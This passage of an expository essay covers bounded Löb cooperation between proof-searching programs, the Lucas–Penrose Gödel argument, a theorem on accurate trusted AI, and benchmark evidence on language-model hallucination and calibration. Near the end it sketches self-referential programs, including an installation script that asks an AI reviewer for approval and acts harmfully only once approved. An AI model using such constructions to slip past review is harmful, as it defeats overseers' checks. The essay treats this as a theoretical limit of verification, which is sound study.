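The same exchange shows that two copies of CupodBot_k *defect* when k is large, even though CupodBot's default is to cooperate. Löb's theorem makes two copies take whichever action they look for a proof of, so it does not favour cooperation.

Even specialists' intuitions about such programs are unreliable. The 2022 paper describes a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The paper states that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. If the program finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, which makes the sentence true whatever the opponent does, because the program does not cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the sentence has a short enough proof, so the program finds one and defects.

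### Proofs that a search will fail

The other nine pairings depend on an open question about the length of proofs. The same question affects the match between PrudentBot and FairBot if all their searches have the same limit k. PrudentBot then needs a proof, at most k symbols long, that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. FairBot_k defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot's proof must show that no such proof exists within k symbols.

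A contradiction in the system would let it prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. So a proof that this search fails comes close to proving that the system has no contradiction of about k symbols. The system can prove this for any given k by checking every text up to that length, but that proof is far longer than k symbols, and nobody knows whether one of about k symbols exists. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove that, for large k, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate if PrudentBot's proof fits within k symbols and both defect if it doesn't.

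In the version without limits, PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by assuming Con(PA) in its second test. With limits, assuming a stronger axiom doesn't remove the need for a longer search. PrudentBot could probably cooperate with FairBot again if the limit on its second search were large enough for the exhaustive check.

### How much searching is enough

The theorem shows that there is a threshold k̂ above which two FairBots cooperate, but does not give its value. Levine lists finding an explicit k̂ for some particular proof system as an open problem for mathematicians. The more general question is how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. As a start, Levine suggests running the searches in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

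The polynomial bound from the Lean work helps little in practice here. Even ignoring constant factors, k overtakes the sixteenth power of its base-2 logarithm only when k is above 10³². The true threshold may be far lower.

Levine's statement of the problem also implies that Critch's argument has a gap. Levine asks for a proof of "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" and then refers to a "repaired" argument for cooperation. The first phrase probably refers to the condition that f(k) outgrows E(c·log k). Critch assumes this condition is true, but his proof requires that S can prove it, and a true statement about how fast functions grow may be unprovable in S. When f(k) is k and E is a polynomial, the condition is easy to prove. The Lean proof also establishes the result for two equal FairBots without using Critch's argument, but the Lean results assume a common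 limit, so they do not replace his theorem about unequal FairBots.

The search would be infeasible even if k̂ were known. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues regard the search as finite but impractical. They determined the outcomes by proving what the programs would do instead of running them.

A real program would need a faster way to look for proofs, but a faster search could undermine the argument for cooperation. The step from □_k A to B assumes that a FairBot finds a proof of A whenever one exists within its limit. A fast prover that sometimes misses short proofs violates this assumption, so its designers would have to show that it finds the proofs the argument depends on.

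### Which conditions the programs must meet

The bridging assumptions are readable source code, a suitable proof system and enough proof search. Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as an artificial feature of their set-up. A player could show the opponent FairBot's code and then run DefectBot. The opponent's proof would be correct, but it would be about FairBot rather than DefectBot. Some trusted party or device has to guarantee that each program receives the code its opponent actually runs.

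The two programs can use different proof systems and still cooperate if both systems include a common core in which Löb's argument works. One of the systems can even have a false axiom. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

To conclude that two FairBots cooperate, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The conclusion does not need this assumption, since each program cooperates as soon as it finds the proof that the other will. FairBot needs soundness to avoid cooperating with defectors. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The opponent always defects because there is no such proof, but a FairBot that accepts the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove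 that the opponent will cooperate, and so cooperates with it.

If the opponent always stops and gives an answer, consistency is enough to protect FairBot. PA proves whichever answer the opponent gives, and a consistent system that contains PA cannot also prove the other answer. A FairBot that runs a limited proof search in such a system is therefore safe against every opponent of this kind, however small the limit. If the limit is too small, FairBot defects when it could have cooperated.

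An agent that reads its opponent's code and cooperates because it judges the opponent likely to cooperate lacks this protection, since its judgement may be wrong. Levine suggests that logical induction could supply the probabilities for such an agent while it is still searching for a proof. But the FairBot theorem covers only programs that wait for the proof before cooperating.

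## Whether people can know what a machine cannot

FairBot finds out what another program will do by proving things about its code. People can prove things about programs too, and Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that this gives them a permanent advantage over machines. He claimed that for any machine, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove but a person can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If Lucas and Penrose are right, no AI that runs on a computer can know all the mathematics that people can know. In 2025, two computer scientists published a more limited theorem about AI systems that people trust.

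### Lucas's game

Lucas presents his argument as a game. His opponent, the mechanist, believes that the mind is a machine and has to name one machine that can do all the mathematics that Lucas can do. Lucas then reasons as follows:

1. The machine has only finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions. If we write these down as rules and axioms, we get a formal system that proves exactly the sentences the machine can produce as true.
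2. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is true exactly when this system does not prove it.
3. If the system is consistent, it does not prove G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. Lucas can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything that Lucas can do.

The mechanist can build a better machine that has G as an axiom, but that machine has its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, never all machines at once. Lucas accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because if his mind is a machine, it is one particular machine, and he insists that the mechanist specify it.

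The mechanist might instead propose a machine that adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom, then adds the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on forever. Lucas replies that a finite rule generates all these additions, so a person who knows the rule can construct a sentence that this machine can't prove either. But a machine can also continue after infinitely many additions, by using a program called an ordinal notation to keep track of its steps. To see that such a machine is truthful, a person has to know that the program it uses really is an ordinal notation. Every truthful machine knows notations only up to some limit. If Lucas assumes that a person has no such limit, he assumes from the start that the person is not a machine.

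The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that if the machine chooses its axioms at random, it is not a model of an intelligent mind, and if it follows a rule, Gödel's method applies to the rule. This reply needs a small repair, because the sentences that the machine never drops may not be computably enumerable: no finite observation shows that it will keep an axiom forever. But a formula of arithmetic can still define this set of sentences, so some sentence is true exactly when it is not in the set. If the machine keeps only truths, that sentence is true and the machine never accepts it permanently.

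### The missing premise

In step 4, Lucas must know that the system is consistent to see that G is true. Otherwise he knows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as Gödel showed in proving his second theorem.

Penrose's conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* includes the same condition. He wrote that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. An algorithm is sound if it produces only truths. Mathematicians could still use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers 1995) reconstructs the simplest form of the reasoning. If we know that we are sound, and we know that a system F captures our reasoning, then we know that F is sound. We would then know F's Gödel sentence, which F cannot prove, so F would not capture our reasoning. This is essentially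 Reinhardt's theorem applied to people instead of machines. The argument is valid, but it rules out only a system that we know to capture our reasoning.

Gödel lectured in 1951 on what his theorems imply about the mind. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* quotes him as saying that people contradict themselves if they claim to know for certain that some set of axioms is correct and also believe that it contains all of mathematics. He did not rule out a machine that produces exactly the mathematics people can prove, but he said people could never know with certainty that everything it produced was correct. He added that, if such a machine existed, people would mistake their inability to understand themselves for a sign that their minds were inexhaustible.

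Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show how strong the missing premise is. Suppose the mechanist's machine proves whatever follows from PA and this hypothesis. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis can be stated as the claim that every number passes a certain mechanical test. If the hypothesis is true, all the machine's axioms are true, so the machine is consistent. If it is false, some number fails the test and PA proves that it fails, so the machine proves a contradiction. To know that this machine is consistent, Lucas would therefore have to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

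Lucas could reply that an ideal human mind could settle the question, even if he cannot. But he needs an ideal mind that can tell, for every machine, whether it is consistent. No program can do this, so if Lucas starts by assuming that people can, he has already assumed that they are not machines.

### Benacerraf's replies

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. The machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, cannot derive her Gödel sentence from her axioms by her rules, but neither can Lucas, because no such derivation exists. Lucas can perhaps prove the sentence informally by going beyond Maud's axioms, but Gödel's theorem does not obviously prevent Maud from doing the same.

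Lucas could reply that Maud's formal system is meant to cover everything she can produce as true, including the results of informal arguments. If she is consistent, she then cannot produce her Gödel sentence as true by any method. But it is much harder to know that she is consistent. For example, Maud might be a computer that runs a theorem prover for PA and also writes essays about mathematics. We have good reason to think that the theorem prover is consistent, but she may argue in an essay for a sentence that it does not prove. If the system also covers her essays, it has a Gödel sentence that she never asserts as long as she is consistent, but we have little reason to be sure that the essays never contradict each other.

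Benacerraf also argues that, in philosophy, Gödel's theorems typically refute a combination of views, and that it takes further argument to decide which to give up. Lucas combines the views that he is a machine, that he knows which machine he is, and that he knows this machine is consistent. He gives up the first, but he could instead conclude that he is a machine and does not know which one.

### Gödel's disjunction

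In the 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a conclusion that does not depend on knowing which machine one might be. He called it a "mathematically established fact" that at least one of these statements is true:

- No machine produces exactly the mathematical sentences that an ideal human mind can prove.
- There are truths of arithmetic that no human mind could ever prove.

To prove this, suppose the first statement is false, so that some machine produces exactly what an ideal human mind can prove. Everything the mind can prove is true, so the machine produces only true sentences. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence φ that the machine does not produce, so the mind cannot prove it. The mind cannot prove ¬φ either, because ¬φ is false. So φ is a truth that no human mind could ever establish, and the second statement is true.

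The proof assumes that whatever an ideal mind can prove is true. Gödel's argument relies on a similar assumption, that the system equivalent to the mind is consistent, which *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) describes as a well-known weakness. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either claim.

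Koellner examines what can be proved in EAT, which is Epistemic Arithmetic with a truth predicate for its sentences. K now stands for what an ideal human mind can prove. Reinhardt had shown that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT and had distinguished three claims a mechanist might make. In the table, "K = W_e" means "I can know exactly the arithmetical sentences that program e lists".

| The mechanist's claim | In symbols | Status in EAT |
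|---|---|---|
| Some program lists exactly what I can know. | ∃e(K = W_e) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| I can know that some program does. | K(∃e(K = W_e)) | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular program of which I can know this. | ∃eK(K = W_e) | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

Lucas and Penrose want to refute the claim in the top row, but their argument refutes only the one in the bottom row. The top claim is consistent with EAT, so no argument that uses only the axioms of EAT can refute it. Koellner thinks these axioms include everything Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly assume.

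The axioms do not prove the top claim either. Under the earlier reading of K(φ) as "it is true that φ", the axioms hold but the claim is false. EAT therefore leaves open whether the mind is a machine.

### Penrose's new argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to do without the premise that we know which machine we are. His new argument merely supposes that I am some machine F and derives a contradiction:

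1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F lists exactly what I can know. Let F′ be the system that contains F, the sentence "I am F", and everything that follows from them.
2. I know that I am truthful. So if I am F, then F lists only truths, and so does F′.
3. If F′ lists only truths, its Gödel sentence is true and F′ does not prove it.
4. So I know that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. Since F lists everything I can know, it lists this conditional. F′ also contains "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts line 3.

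The argument works for any F, so it seems to show that I am not a machine. But the argument needs a single sentence, "I am F", that covers everything I know, including sentences that contain "I am F". Line 5 uses such a sentence. Epistemic Arithmetic has no sentence of this kind, and adding the truth predicate of EAT does not help, because that predicate does not apply to sentences that contain it.

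Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that Penrose's argument needs "type-free" notions of truth and provability, which apply to all sentences, including those that contain these notions. But the knower paradox shows that if knowledge is a type-free predicate, the claim that I know my own truthfulness can lead to a contradiction even if I am not a machine, so the contradiction does not show that I am not F. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concludes that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if his truth predicate is unrestricted. The usual restrictions either make his reasoning invalid or force him to add assumptions. Koellner's system DTK has both type-free notions, and he shows that Gödel's disjunction is provable there too.

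According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose also argued that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. These claims need further premises about the brain even if the mathematical argument succeeds.

### People who make mistakes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument cannot show that such a machine falls short of a person. Lucas replies that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. They are unwilling to assert everything, and they withdraw something when they notice a contradiction. He compares their mistakes to a machine's occasional malfunctions.

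Lucas also considers a machine that rejects one of two statements whenever it has proved both p and not-p, for example the one with the longer proof. He thinks such a machine would be a poor model of a mind, because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another only to avoid a contradiction.

His reply shows that people try to be consistent, but the argument requires them to *know* that they are. Lucas himself notes that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. He grants that nobody can be completely certain the same will not happen to arithmetic, and says that if it did, we would revise our axioms. But being willing to revise our axioms does not show that they are consistent now. A machine could also have a rule for revising its axioms when it finds a contradiction.

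LaForte, Hayes and Ford (1998) argue in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* that Penrose's case depends on ambiguities between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms. The word "sound" can illustrate this. In everyday speech, a mathematician's reasoning is sound if she is careful and usually corrects her errors, which many mathematicians can claim. In Gödel's argument, "sound" means that none of the infinitely many sentences she could arrive at is false, and she has no comparable grounds for claiming that.

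### An AI that never errs and that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system with two desirable properties must lack a third. They do not claim that people surpass every machine. In the version they presented at a symposium in 2026, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, they renamed the "safe" property "accurate" and the "AGI" property "human-level reasoning", which fit the definitions better.

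Their AI system A receives a problem and either answers it or replies "don't know". They define the three properties as follows:

- A is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. They may rely on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

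By their theorem, a system that is both accurate and trusted does not have human-level reasoning. In the main proof, A has to decide whether a given program is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input. The simplest version of the proof assumes that A always replies and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that contains its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. They call it the Gödel program, and it works like this:

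1. Ask A whether the Gödel program is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", run forever.
3. If A gives any other reply, stop.

If A answered "well-behaved", the program would run forever and A's answer would be false. Since A is accurate, it does not give this answer. The program therefore stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can give this proof, so by the definition above, humans have a solution to a problem that A cannot solve.

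### When the AI may run forever or answer at random

The Gödel program cannot wait for A's answer if A might never return one. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore give the Gödel program two inputs, another program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of a run of A on P. If the trace is valid and ends with A classifying P as well-behaved, the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of P's output. Otherwise it stops at once.

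Suppose A is accurate. The Gödel program runs P only if A could call P well-behaved, so P stops, and the Gödel program then stops too. Now suppose a valid trace showed A calling the Gödel program itself well-behaved. If the program received its own code and this trace, it would have to output its own output with "Not" in front. No text can equal itself with "Not" in front, so the program would never finish and A's answer would be false.

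The trace also records any random choices A makes. If A had even a one-in-a-billion chance of calling the Gödel program well-behaved, there would be a trace in which it did so. If A is accurate, that chance must therefore be exactly zero.

The revised version extends the result to other questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. In this case, the program queries A about whether the program is harmless, and does something harmful only if A answers yes. If A is accurate, it cannot answer yes, so the program is harmless. This proof assumes that A always replies and never enters a harmful state itself.

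### Silence until the deadline

Many problems about programs become solvable with a time limit of T steps, because one can run the program for that long and see what happens. Panigrahy and Sharan show that an accurate AI, A, may still need almost all of that time. They construct a program that gives A the question "Will this program stop within T steps?" The program stops if A answers no and runs forever if A gives any other reply.

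The program can stop only after A has answered no. If it stopped within T steps, that answer would be false, so if A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, however large T is.

A could also answer no. The program takes a fixed number of steps, c, on top of those A takes. If A answered no in fewer than T − c steps, the program would stop before the deadline and A would be wrong. An accurate A that runs for fewer than T − c steps must therefore reply "don't know". If T is a trillion and c is 100, A would have to run for at least 999,999,999,900 steps before it could correctly answer no.

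Panigrahy and Sharan translate this into a problem about networks. Each state of the program is a point, each step is an arrow to the next point, and the problem is to decide whether any path leads from the starting state to a state where the program has stopped. For a network of size T, the AI again needs almost T steps, although there is a short proof that no such path exists.

### Answers that are only probably right

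One might try to avoid the theorem by asking for reliable probabilities instead of perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan call A *calibrated* if, whenever A has a nonzero chance p of answering "halts" for a program, the program's probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. They require the same for the answer "does not halt". For example, if a program is certain to halt, A must either never answer "halts" or do so at least 75% of the time.

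They construct a program that runs A repeatedly on the program itself to estimate p, the probability that A answers "halts". If p seems above one half, the program runs forever. If it seems below one half, the program stops. The estimate is right with probability at least 0.99 unless p is exactly one half, in which case the program usually keeps estimating forever. The table shows what happens for each value of p.

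| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| Exactly 0 | At least 0.99 | Possibly |

A calibrated system therefore never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan state the stronger conclusion that A always replies "don't know". But their definition seems to let A answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time. The program's probability of not halting is at most 0.01, so A would remain within the permitted 0.25. These answers would almost always be wrong, so they would not help A solve the problem.

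Calibration usually means something weaker than what Panigrahy and Sharan require, which is that A be nearly right about every program. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about a particular day. An AI could be well calibrated in the usual sense and give this program some middling probability, much as a logical inductor does with sentences about its own prices.

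### The advantage of being someone else

In each of these constructions, A's answer changes the fact it is about. The Gödel program stops as long as A does not call it well-behaved, so "well-behaved" would be a false answer from A but is a true one from anyone else. Similarly, you cannot truthfully say "I am not speaking", although someone else can truthfully say that you are not speaking.

We can therefore do the same to a person. Suppose Ann never makes a false statement about computers, and her friends know this. A computer program displays the question "Will this program ever stop?" It runs forever if she types "yes" within an hour, and otherwise stops. Ann cannot type "yes" without being wrong, so her friends can conclude that she will not type it and that the program will stop. They can solve a problem that Ann cannot solve within the hour, but this does not make them better reasoners.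 The example works whether or not Ann's mind is a machine.

The outsider can also be a machine. Let B be another AI system that has the assumption "A is accurate" among its axioms. B can give the same proof and correctly answer that A's Gödel program is well-behaved. In the terms used earlier, a machine that totally endorses A can know things that A does not. B has its own Gödel program, and a third system or a person who trusts B can give the correct answer about it.

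Even the same AI can sometimes solve the problem on a second attempt. In the simplest version, the Gödel program sends A a fixed question and A replies "don't know". If we later show the AI a record of this exchange and ask again, it can see that the program received "don't know" and stopped. It can then answer correctly, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone trusting A. The theorem still applies, because A together with the record is a new system with its own Gödel program. But an AI agent that records its earlier answers is not stuck forever on a particular Gödel program of this simple kind.

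The human solution also depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A calls the Gödel program well-behaved, the program runs forever, and the people who trusted A have "proved" a falsehood. Without the assumption, they can prove only that *if* A is accurate, the program is well-behaved, and A can prove that too. Panigrahy and Sharan count the human solution as provably correct when it is scientifically accepted that A is accurate. But the general version of the proof requires A to be right about every program it calls well-behaved, and no finite number of tests can establish that.

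The definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding. A system that solved every famous open problem in mathematics but missed one Gödel program would not meet it. Hardly any person would meet it either, since it requires solving every problem that some human can solve. In the 2025 version, Panigrahy and Sharan allow readers to treat the definition as one of superintelligence instead. They compare a system that fails it to a chess program that struggles with positions most human players can solve. The comparison is imperfect because a Gödel program, unlike a chess position, depends on the system being tested.

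### Worst cases and new axioms

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they point out that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also concern worst cases and still identified limits that no one can overcome. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that query an AI about themselves may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

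For example, suppose a company uses an AI to review its software, and an engineer writes an installation script that asks the AI to approve the script before it runs. If the script did harm only after the AI approved it, an accurate reviewer could not call it harmless. The reviewer could reply "don't know" and leave the decision to a person, which would be a small burden if such scripts were rare.

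Panigrahy and Sharan also consider improving A, for example by adding an axiom or by training a new system A′ to solve A's Gödel program. They point out that A′ then has its own Gödel program. Lucas gave the same answer to the mechanist who offered him a better machine. But people can solve the new program only if they also trust A′, and their evidence about A may not apply to a newly trained system.

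Their trust does carry over if A′ differs from A only by accepting the axiom "A is accurate" and what follows from it. If A is accurate, so is A′, and we can repeat this step endlessly, as in the series of truthful successors described earlier. None of these systems has human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, but each system after the first solves the previous one's Gödel program by the same short proof that people use.

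## How far language models and theorem-proving systems meet the assumptions

A knowing machine has one list of known sentences, which is closed under logic and, in most of the theorems, contains only truths. Nobody writes such a list for a language model. Training gives the model a way to choose the next word, and people find out what it "knows" by asking it questions. Most tests use short factual questions, so they give only indirect evidence about which sentences of arithmetic the model knows.

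### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. That seems right for the birthday, but not in every case. Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier that could identify a right answer from a model's internal states even when the model never produced that answer.

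Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they did, the first answer counted, and otherwise the model abstained. This produced fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The procedure would have changed nothing if each model had one fixed answer to every question and judged agreement correctly.

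Fixing the seed and the exact command still gives a deterministic model a single list, as Alexander's definition requires. But different seeds and commands give the model a great many such lists, and a benchmark score averages over answers from different lists.

### Consequences that a model misses

Kalai's group also asked chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and two other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Coding the word as a number turns the question into one of arithmetic, and PA proves the answer. So these models, tested in May 2025, failed on a very easy sentence of the kind the theorems are about.

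A model that writes out the letters and counts them one by one is more likely to get the count right, because it works through the intermediate steps instead of guessing the result. A model can reach more consequences when it has more time to work. Alexander's command allows unlimited time, whereas a benchmark usually tests a single reply.

No model with a time limit can achieve full closure. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) consider models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such model can always determine whether one formula of propositional logic follows from another. For first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", no program can always determine this, even with unlimited time. But a program can list all the valid sentences, so these results do not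 rule out closure under the listing definition.

Models can also fail to use a fact they have learned. Kalai and colleagues mention the "reversal curse" as one cause of error. A model that has learned the name of someone's mother may be unable to name that woman's child.

We cannot idealize a model that contradicts itself just by closing its list of sentences under logical consequence. The three birthdays are incompatible, since a person has only one. If a model's list contained all three, along with that fact and every logical consequence, it would contain every sentence. We would first have to remove the contradictions, and there are many ways to do that, each of which gives a different machine.

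### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes work by Kalai and his co-authors, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |

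The older model, o4-mini, gives slightly more right answers than the newer one and almost three times as many wrong ones, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose models and training methods by such scores, which a guess can raise but never lower.

One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, then the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, where p is the model's probability of being right. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When the questions stated their scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. The number of falsehoods a model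 asserts therefore depends partly on its instructions, so anyone who claims that a model is truthful has to specify those instructions.

Training can also make models abstain more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when they were uncertain. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

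The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original edition of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the lowest rate among the models tested was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In October 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The company changed the questions in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

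A different model, Claude Fable 5.1, had the most right answers, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description suggests, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In an earlier set of results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can just say so, while a model that knows a little Māori has to work out how confident to be.

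Questions about things that do not exist test abstention more cleanly. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". In 33.6% of 11,399 responses, the model assigned the invented species to a group. This error rate ranged from 0.5% (one error in 200) for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The larger gpt-5 made more errors than gpt-5-nano, at 2.5%.

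None of these models is truthful in the sense of E3, which allows no errors, but a theorem may need much less than E3. The proof of Reinhardt's theorem uses only the assumption that the machine is truthful about what one program prints. A model that is often wrong about microbes could still be right about that program, and these benchmarks do not test whether it is.

### Why imitation produces errors

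In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every training text is correct. They relate the model's errors to the simpler task of telling valid texts from invalid ones.

Suppose all plausible texts are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. In the simpler task, half the test cases are training texts and half are errors chosen at random. We can use the model for this task by accepting a text if the model's probability of producing it is greater than 1/|E|. Let r be the share of test cases that this rule gets wrong. Let δ be the difference between the accepted texts' total probability under the model and their total probability in the training data.

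1. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the errors and rejects a share b of the training texts. Each kind makes up half the test, so 2r = a + b.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore produces accepted errors with a total probability of at least a.
3. The rejected texts have total probability b in the training data, so the model gives them at least b − δ.
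4. Each rejected text has probability at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them have at most |V|/|E| in total. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to rejected errors.
5. Adding lines 2 and 4, the model produces an error with probability at least 2r − δ − |V|/|E|.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If a birthday is absent from the training texts, no judge can tell the true date from the others, so r is large. Kalai and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Pretrained models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the data.

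The result requires δ to be small. Training a model to imitate its data tends to make δ small, but it may not stay small after later training. A model that learned to say "I don't know" instead of guessing dates would no longer match the training data, so the bound would no longer imply that it must make errors. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Judging one's own reliability

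A calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were correct. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that both a model's internal activations and its replies to direct questions help predict its accuracy.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this test can miss systematic errors. A model that has learned a popular misconception, for example, may repeat it every time.

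Even a perfectly calibrated model may not know that it is truthful. Suppose such a model lists every sentence of which it is at least 90% sure. It should expect some of them to be false, unless it is certain of nearly all of them. If it lists a sentence φ with 90% confidence, it can accept "if I list φ, then φ" with about 90% confidence. Reinhardt's theorem requires the model to *know* that conditional and to be able to combine it with other knowledge without losing confidence. Better calibration therefore gives a model that makes mistakes a more accurate estimate of how often it is wrong, but brings it no closer to knowing that it is truthful.

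### Reports about one's own workings

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether language models can notice changes to their own internal states. He found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's activations during a conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. This suggests that such models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their internal states.

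The theorems about a machine that knows its own code do not require the machine to introspect. An agent can read its weights from a file, as an engineer can, even if it cannot sense what they are doing. But noticing one injected concept takes far less self-knowledge than knowing which program lists everything the agent knows.

Suzgun and colleagues found that language models did not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth. A model's statement "I know that I am truthful" is therefore poor evidence that the model has anything like the knowledge expressed by K(φ) → φ for every φ.

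### When only checked proofs count

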